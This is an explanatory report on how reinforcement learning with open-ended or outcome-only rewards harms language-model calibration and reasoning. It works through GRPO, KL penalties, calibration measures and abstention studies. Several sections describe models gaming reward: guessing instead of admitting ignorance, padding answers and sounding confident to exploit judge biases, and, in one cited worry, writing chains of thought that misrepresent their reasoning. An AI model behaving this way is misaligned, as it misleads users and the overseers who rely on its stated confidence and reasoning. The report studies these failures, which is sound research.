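# How open-ended training objectives affect calibration and reasoning in language models

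## What open-ended objectives, calibration and reasoning collapse are

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant or software agent in two stages. They first train it to predict text that people have written. Then they adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer key can supply the score for a sum, but there is no answer key for an essay, personal advice or a research plan, so the score has to come from something looser, such as a second model that imitates human preferences. An open-ended objective is a training target of this kind, where many outputs can count as good and no answer key determines which ones do.

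Training on such targets can harm a model's calibration and its written reasoning. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about eight in ten are right. The written reasoning can become very short, repetitive, identical from one problem to the next, or unreadable, and "reasoning collapse" is an umbrella term for all of these. Training with a full answer key causes some of the same problems, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from open-endedness.

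### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Suppose "rain" follows a certain phrase 30 per cent of the time, and treat every other token as "not rain". A model that gives "rain" a probability of 30 per cent has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 90 per cent has an average loss of 1.64. The average loss is lowest at 30 per cent, the true probability. A score that a forecaster optimises by reporting the true probability, as this one is, is called a proper scoring rule.

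Pretraining therefore favours well-calibrated probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe base models, which have only been pretrained, as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They add that later training hurts calibration, even where it improves accuracy.

In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to copy and learns from rewards for its own outputs. The model is called the policy, written π(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output earns a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides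 by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of that output. If one output in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not raise or lower any output's probability.

Pretraining provides a target for every token, while a reward is usually one number for a whole output. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, point out that standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. As a result, a sloppy sentence in a high-scoring essay becomes more likely along with the good ones.

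The point matters more when the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) write this as two draws, first a chain of thought z given the prompt x, then an answer y given both. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks only y, by comparing it with a known answer or running a test on it, and usually returns 1 or 0. Training therefore makes a chain of thought more or less likely according to the reward for the answer that followed it, and the soundness of its steps affects the reward only through its effect on the answer.

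### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Usage is not settled, and the two common meanings come close to being opposites.

Some researchers call a task open-ended when what counts as a good answer is left open. Jin and colleagues train a model to write small web applications. They note that many different programs can satisfy the same request, that the user leaves most of the criteria unstated, and that an application can be partly right. Bhaskar and colleagues give essay outlines and meal plans as examples. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call training on writing and roleplay "open-ended reinforcement learning".

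Writers on AI safety forums tend to call training open-ended when it rewards the result but leaves the model free to choose how to reach it. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brandes worries about models that become more capable through "open-ended RL". In the comments, he explains that he means training that rewards a model for solving complex problems, which he associates with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. He excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human preferences that makes assistants agreeable to use, because he thinks it adds little capability. He worries that a model rewarded for final results will produce any tokens that help to reach them, including a chain of thought that misrepresents how it got there.

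A mathematics problem with one numerical answer is open-ended in Brandes's sense of the term, but a poetry contest with human raters is not. The reverse is true in the sense used by Li and colleagues. A research agent that works for hours and submits its report to a judge model is open-ended in both senses.

This report distinguishes open-ended objectives from outcome-only rewards. An open-ended objective is a target that can't be checked against an answer key. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final result, so it doesn't score the reasoning or the stated confidence. Many training runs have both features, such as when a reward model scores an essay but ignores the chain of thought before it. When such a run goes wrong, it takes some care to tell which feature caused the problem.

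### Where the reward comes from

The most closed source of a score is an answer key. For example, a diner asks the model for a 15 per cent tip on a bill of 48, and a program checks whether the answer is 7.20. Yang and colleagues also list the environment as a source, as when a program runs or a player wins a game. For most purposes it can be grouped with the answer key, because in both cases the score depends on a fact outside the model.

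When a model's answer can't be checked exactly, training can use a reference answer instead. Suppose an advice service has a letter that a lawyer once wrote to a tenant. Training can ignore the model's own letter and base the reward on how probable the lawyer's letter becomes after the model's chain of thought. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study this reward in the form log π(a*|x,z), where a* is the reference answer, x is the prompt and z is the chain of thought. They note that it matches the log loss used in pretraining. Without the logarithm, the reward is the probability of reproducing the reference word for word. For a 200-token letter in which each token has probability one half, that is about 6 in 10^61. The logarithm of that number is about −139, which an algorithm can still compare with −138. In their experiments,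 the model learned nothing on long answers from rewards based on the probability itself.

Then there are preferences. Two people draft a wedding toast and a third says which is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on post-training, describes preferences as what developers reach for when there is no right answer. To turn comparisons into scores, they fit a reward model r by the Bradley–Terry formula, which goes back to 1952:

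P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so you can't tell from a score of 5 alone whether a toast is any good. The score also loses information because it compresses many factors into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

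Rubrics spell out the criteria. A rubric for a family's weekly meal plan might require five dinners, no nuts and a total within budget, and a judge model checks the plan against each requirement. Jin and colleagues build such a reward for their web applications in layers. Output in the wrong format, or with errors in the source code, gets 0. An application that fails when it runs gets 0.1. One that runs without failing gets 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P), where P is the sum of the penalties for the requirements it violates, so penalties of 0.25 leave a reward of 0.8. The reward also depends on how the judge assigns scores. Li and colleagues compared judges that gave graded scores, ticked off a checklist or deducted points for flaws, and found that the same responses received quite different spreads of scores.

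Finally, the model can supply its own reward. For example, it might be asked ten times which of two phone contracts costs less over two years, with a reward of 1 for each answer that agrees with the majority. If seven samples name the same contract, those seven get the reward whether or not they are right. Other methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence directly. Self-generated rewards don't fit neatly on a scale from closed to open, because the training doesn't use a correct answer even when the problem has one. As *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes of one such method, majority voting needs problems from which a program can extract a short answer to count, and these problems often do have a correct answer.

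Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. That seems right as a tendency, but how strongly the algorithm optimizes a reward also matters, not just where the reward comes from.

### Reward minus a penalty

When developers train on a reward model, they usually charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

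E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is an output and r(x,y) is the reward for that output. E is the average over outputs sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is typically the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over outputs sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when π puts probability on outputs that are rare under π_ref. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, in practice, the penalty is used to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

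This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best choice.

An invented case with three possible replies to one prompt shows what β does.

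| Reply | Probability under the reference | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 34% | under 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 1.0 | 47% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 1.2 | 19% | 71% |

With the heavy penalty, the policy favours the higher-scoring replies but still produces all three. With the light penalty, C takes most of the probability because its reward is 0.2 higher than B's, a difference that could easily be noise in the reward model. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring reply that has nonzero probability under the reference. A reply with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

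Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also knew it by 2007, and people working on language models largely rediscovered it independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is an idealisation because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges, practical algorithms optimise stand-ins that only approximate the objective. Lambert also notes in *Lecture 10* that best practice for the penalty differs under RLVR.

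In this formula, the final probability of a reply depends on its probability under the reference model and on its reward. Neither quantity measures how often such replies are correct, so the objective preserves any calibration the model had after pretraining only if the reward happens to.

### Measuring calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the usual definition of calibration, in which a predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions and is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that always states 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated.

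In a hypothetical example, a model answers ten questions. It gives 90 per cent confidence for each of five answers, four of which are correct. It gives 60 per cent confidence for each of the other five, two of which are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The first five answers have an accuracy of 0.8 and a mean confidence of 0.9, so their gap is 0.1. The other five have an accuracy of 0.4 and a mean confidence of 0.6, so their gap is 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

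The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual answers rather than groups, where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 90 per cent confidence, the four right answers add 0.01 each to the total and the one wrong answer adds 0.81. At 60 per cent, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong answers add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

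The two measures part company once the model changes what it claims about the same ten answers:

| Stated confidence, first five / last five | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% / 40% | 0 | 0.200 |

If a model gives 60 per cent confidence for all ten answers and six are right, its ECE is perfect, but its confidence no longer shows which answers to double-check. The Brier score penalises this loss of information because it is a proper scoring rule. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, which papers rarely justify, and it can be quite inaccurate on small samples.

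Both measures need a confidence figure, and there is more than one way to get one from a language model. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer. The model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80 per cent sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer as a sign of confidence. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and people who use a chatbot see only the words. Token probabilities are also less useful for long answers, because a claim can be phrased in many ways and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the claim is true.

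There is also no agreed definition of a correct essay, so researchers have no agreed measure of calibration for open-ended text. They can still train a model on an open-ended objective and then test its calibration on questions that have answers, but developers seldom publish the results of such tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

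### Entropy and the forms of collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits (with logarithms to base 2). If one of the four has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Low entropy can be appropriate, as after "two plus two equals". It shows that the model is sure, but Yang and colleagues caution against reading it as a probability of being correct.

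Reasoning collapse takes four forms. The chain of thought can shrink to almost nothing, as it did when Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded the log-probability of reference answers that no program could check. It can have much the same wording in every sample, whatever the problem, which *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls low-entropy collapse. The wording can also vary from sample to sample but no longer depend on the problem, which the same paper calls template collapse. Finally, the text can turn into jargon that people cannot read, a tendency that one commenter under Brandes's post attributes to some reinforcement learning techniques.

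Entropy is a poor way to detect template collapse. Researchers usually use it to measure how much the samples for one problem differ from each other, and those samples can stay varied even when a model writes the same boilerplate for every problem. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. Low entropy does not prove collapse either. Wang and colleagues use a separate category, "compressed reasoning", for chains of thought that hardly vary between samples but still follow the problem.

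## Why rewarding only the final answer produces overconfidence

The effect of an outcome-only reward on confidence is easiest to see when there is an answer key. Suppose a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a user asks what year a footbridge in a small town opened. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing the year correctly, a guess scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing would still score better on average if the chance were 1 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives 0 for declining to answer, then declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

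GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same prompt, turns this difference in reward into a change in behaviour. Suppose the model writes ten responses about the footbridge. Five say "I don't know", five name a year, and one of those years is right. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right guess has an advantage of 3 and the other nine responses have −0.33 each. The advantages of the guesses add up to +1.67 and those of the abstentions to −1.67, so training moves probability from abstaining to guessing. If all five guesses had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero. An abstention can never have a positive advantage, because 0 is the lowest reward available.

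When only the final answer is rewarded, the confidence a model states doesn't change the reward for any given answer. "1934, though I'm only 20 per cent sure" earns exactly as much as "1934, and I'm certain". On average, then, the reward doesn't push stated confidence up or down. Stated confidence can still drift, because the same parameters produce everything else the model writes, and the reward does nothing to correct it. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time can go on doing so until training ends, unless developers change the reward to score stated confidence as well.

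Training is more likely to remove doubt expressed before the answer than doubt expressed after it. If a model has some sense of its own uncertainty, responses that begin hesitantly should be wrong more often than responses that begin firmly. They then earn less reward on average, so training makes hesitation rarer along with wrong answers.

### Calibration before reinforcement learning

Pretraining gives a model a better start, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Kalai and colleagues extend this reasoning from single tokens to whole responses. They consider all the responses to which a base model gives more than a certain probability. For example, the model might give these responses a total probability of 80 per cent when they make up only 60 per cent of real text, a gap of 0.2. They then multiply the model's probabilities for these responses by a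 factor s and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. They show that the slope of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, has the same size as the gap.

If the slope isn't zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. In this example the best value is 0.375, which brings the total down to 60 per cent and cuts the average loss by about 0.10. Any model flexible enough to make an adjustment this simple should therefore finish pretraining with a small gap. A small gap is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns one probability threshold rather than the whole range.

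A calibrated base model still makes things up. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates and then outputs one of them. The user sees that date but not the low probability the model gave it.

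Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model with a rubric to score responses to open-ended requests. They suspect that even there an admission of ignorance can score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. A developer who uses these scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring so that wrong answers lose points.

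They argue from incentives and don't train a model under each grading scheme to compare the results. They also acknowledge that post-training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of the change. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. The plots are now mainly of historical interest because they cover a single model from 2023, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe them as documenting the effect of training on human preferences, so the plots can't show what training with an answer key would have done.

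*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training stages more cleanly by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained to imitate example conversations, using log loss as in pretraining. The third then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that raters preferred. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. We would expect this if log loss keeps models calibrated, but the DPO stage changed the data as well as the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

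The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only as chat assistants, where replies often open with "Certainly" or "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. Some of the overconfidence attributed to training could therefore depend on how researchers present the question.

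### How GRPO can spoil a good reward

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that rewarding good probabilities can fail to solve the guessing problem because of a single step in the training algorithm. They asked models to predict the probability of uncertain events, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what actually happened. This reward is a proper scoring rule, like the loss used in pretraining.

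The first experiment used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a simple table that chose one of 99 tokens, which stood for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category with a "yes" rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below.

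The second experiment used real biological data. Researchers had turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to estimate the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. They compared GRPO with three alternatives. The first was GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. The second, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. The third, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction.

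| Algorithm | Divides by the group's standard deviation | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | No | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | No | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | No | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy hardly differed among the four algorithms, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50 per cent as a "yes", all four were right about 75 per cent of the time on the simulated questions and 67 or 68 per cent on the genes.

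A group with only two different predictions shows how the division causes overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time, and half the group predicts 70 per cent while the other half predicts 80. When the event happens, the prediction of 80 scores 0.13 more. When it doesn't, the prediction of 70 scores 0.41 more. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the advantage is 0.7 × 0.13 for predicting 80 and 0.3 × 0.41 for predicting 70, so 70 comes out ahead by about 0.03, as it should.

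GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation separately for each case. In a group split evenly between two values, every advantage then becomes +1 or −1, so the size of the difference between their rewards no longer matters. The prediction of 80 gets +1 in 70 per cent of cases and −1 in the other 30 per cent, for an average of +0.4, so it now beats the correct prediction. Once the group has moved to 80, 90 beats 80 in the same way, and this continues to the top of the scale.

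For larger groups with a spread of predictions, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of predicting q when the true probability is p (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

p · (r(q,1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q,0) − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r(q,1) is the reward for predicting q when the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. r(q,0), μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities when the event doesn't happen. Without the division by σ₁ and σ₀, the expression is the true advantage. As predictions gather above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain, so predictions move up further and σ₀ grows again.

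They found the same bias in the advantages when they replaced the log score with the Brier score, though they didn't train a model on that version. They also ruled out clipping, which limits the size of each update, as the cause.

The gene result probably overstates GRPO's overconfidence somewhat. Bereket and Leskovec compared all four models at the same point in training, although GRPO's reward on held-out data had begun to fall early. Stopping GRPO when that reward peaked would likely have reduced the overconfidence. The simulated result is harder to dismiss, because the true probabilities are known exactly and the model has nothing else to learn.

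Dropping the division doesn't solve the problem when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two small mathematics models with this reward, without the division or the KL penalty. They measured confidence in a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, then calculated how often a right response had higher confidence than a wrong response to the same problem. This fraction, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. During training, accuracy rose and AUC fell.

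Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that GRPO without the division in effect increases the average confidence gap between right and wrong responses. This average can rise even when fewer pairs are ranked correctly. Suppose the right response leads by 0.2 in one pair and 0.1 in another. If training changes these gaps to 0.9 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.15 to 0.40, but the right response now leads in only one pair. The proof establishes that better rankings aren't guaranteed, while the evidence that rankings get worse comes from the experiments.

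One alternative to GRPO gives more weight to right responses in which the model had little confidence and to wrong responses in which it had a lot. It also ignores some responses that look like lucky guesses or near misses. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the larger model had an AUC of 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after the new method, with roughly the same accuracy across the benchmarks. Both methods used the same kind of answer key, so the key alone can't explain why the model's confidence was a poor guide to correctness after GRPO. The result covers only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters. AUC also measures only how well confidence ranks right responses above wrong ones, so a model could score well while being far too confident in all of its responses.

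### Questions that have no answer

If the guessing argument is right, models should become less willing to decline a question after training with an answer key. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The benchmark also includes ordinary mathematics and science problems with the information needed to solve them removed.

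A good response could say "I don't know", point out what was missing, or answer only part of the question. A judge model labelled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time on a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. One was Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention, or declining to answer, by 24 per cent on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate, and they often invented information missing from the question. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention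 didn't improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

These comparisons don't test reinforcement learning directly. Both reasoning models learned largely by imitating reasoning texts, so their habit of always answering may come from those texts.

More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved when the model learned to imitate good replies, and again when it learned from preferences. It fell after the final stage, RLVR, which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions.

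For most of these questions, training on preferences made the model more likely to admit that it couldn't answer, and training with an answer key made it less likely to. We would expect the reverse if the lack of an answer key were the main source of overconfidence. However, this result comes from one family of models. The order of the training stages was also fixed, so the effect of RLVR might partly depend on the stages before it.

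The models often seem to detect a problem with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought but then gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. This fits the guessing argument well, because under a 1/0 reward, declining a question earns nothing even when the model has detected that the question is doubtful. A system prompt that told models when to abstain raised abstention with little loss of precision.

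### How much of this comes from RLVR

A model's benchmark score can rise simply because it stops declining questions. On a test of 100 questions, a model might answer 60, get 45 right and decline the other 40. After more training, it might give the same 60 answers and guess at the other 40, getting four right. Its score would rise from 45 to 49, while its wrong answers would rise from 15 to 51.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this attempt inflation. They argue that it exaggerates some reported gains in reasoning, as do unequal numbers of attempts and test questions that leaked into the training data. To measure it, they gave models factual questions and recorded how many each model left unanswered. They then calculated accuracy, as well as ECE based on the models' stated confidence, on the questions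 that all the compared models had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Same size, imitation of reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Same size, imitation of reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
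| Same size, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat version | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of unanswered questions fell steeply within each model family, but the counts can't be compared between families because the question sets differed in size. For the Qwen models, imitation alone produced almost the whole drop, so models can evidently learn to always answer without reinforcement learning. The Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning had slightly lower ECE than those trained by imitation.

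DeepSeek is an exception to the general pattern, because R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated than V3 on the shared questions. Its ECE of 0.317 is still poor, however. The shared questions also exclude those that only R1 attempted, where overconfidence is most likely and where Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy as modest. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the claim that RLVR always damages calibration.

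Tu and colleagues say that the costs are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, and that similar patterns appear after training on human preferences and after heavy training on reasoning examples. They still consider RLVR effective for tasks that a program can check. They recommend that developers reward well-judged abstention as well as correctness, report calibration alongside accuracy, and consider stopping a run early if calibration gets worse while the reward is still rising. They also note that reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on fewer outputs, which can raise accuracy while harming calibration.

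An answer key does not prevent miscalibration, so the lack of one can't be its only cause. The same problems can arise when a preference model or a judge supplies the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores wherever they come from, and a judge that scores only the final result rewards expressions of uncertainty no more than an answer key does. But many judges also read the words that express confidence. If they give higher scores to a confident tone, training will push the model towards it directly, whereas tone doesn't affect the score from a program that checks only the year in which a footbridge opened.

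## What preference models and rubric judges reward by mistake

When no program can check an answer, the reward is another model's estimate of how good the answer is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that estimate as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise changes from one grading to the next. It raises the score for a given kind of answer about as often as it lowers it, so it mostly cancels out over the thousands of gradings in a training run. Bias doesn't cancel out, because a judge that adds a little for bullet points does so on every prompt. The training algorithm receives only the total score, so a point of bias counts as much as a point of quality. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when training keeps raising the average bias while true quality stays flat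 or falls.

A model can often raise its score more easily by matching a judge's biases than by improving its answers. To give better gardening advice, it needs to know more about plants, but it can add headings without that knowledge.

In an invented example, a gardener asks why her tomato leaves are turning yellow. A poor reply rambles and names no cause. A hedged reply gives the two most likely causes and explains that the answer depends on how often she waters. A padded reply uses five headings to present one cause as certain. The judge adds 0.10 for length and 0.15 for a confident tone.

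| Reply | True quality | Bias | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hedged | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Padded | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the padded reply beats the hedged one in about 76 per cent of single comparisons. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts how training would change the mix of replies. Suppose the model starts out writing 50 per cent poor, 40 per cent hedged and 10 per cent padded replies.

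| Penalty | Poor | Hedged | Padded | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.2 | 11% | 63% | 26% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | 1% | 59% | 40% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly removes poor replies, so true quality rises along with the judge's score. Once the poor replies are gone, training can only choose between hedged and padded replies, and the judge's bias determines which kind it favors. The judge's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who tracked only that score would not notice a problem.

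### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern, which they call over-optimisation. Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters. They then optimised policies against imperfect copies of it and checked the results with the original. The gold reward rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

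R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. R peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence about 7.4 times. If the formula holds that far out, a policy that drifts further gets a lower gold reward than the starting model.

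Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also leads to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits this kind of training when quality is measured by GPT-4's comparisons. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. They also found that correcting the objective for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

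More human feedback should move the peak further out, but nobody can predict how far. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data and found no clean law for its effect.

The pattern also appears with real preference data. Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert reprints the experiment in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. He regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward only ever correlates with what users want. A heavier KL penalty reduces it but may require more training steps.

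### Confidence and flattery

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models used for PPO training gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the responses were. Correcting the reward for this bias reduced calibration error and left performance about the same, which is good evidence that the bias caused at least part of the overconfidence.

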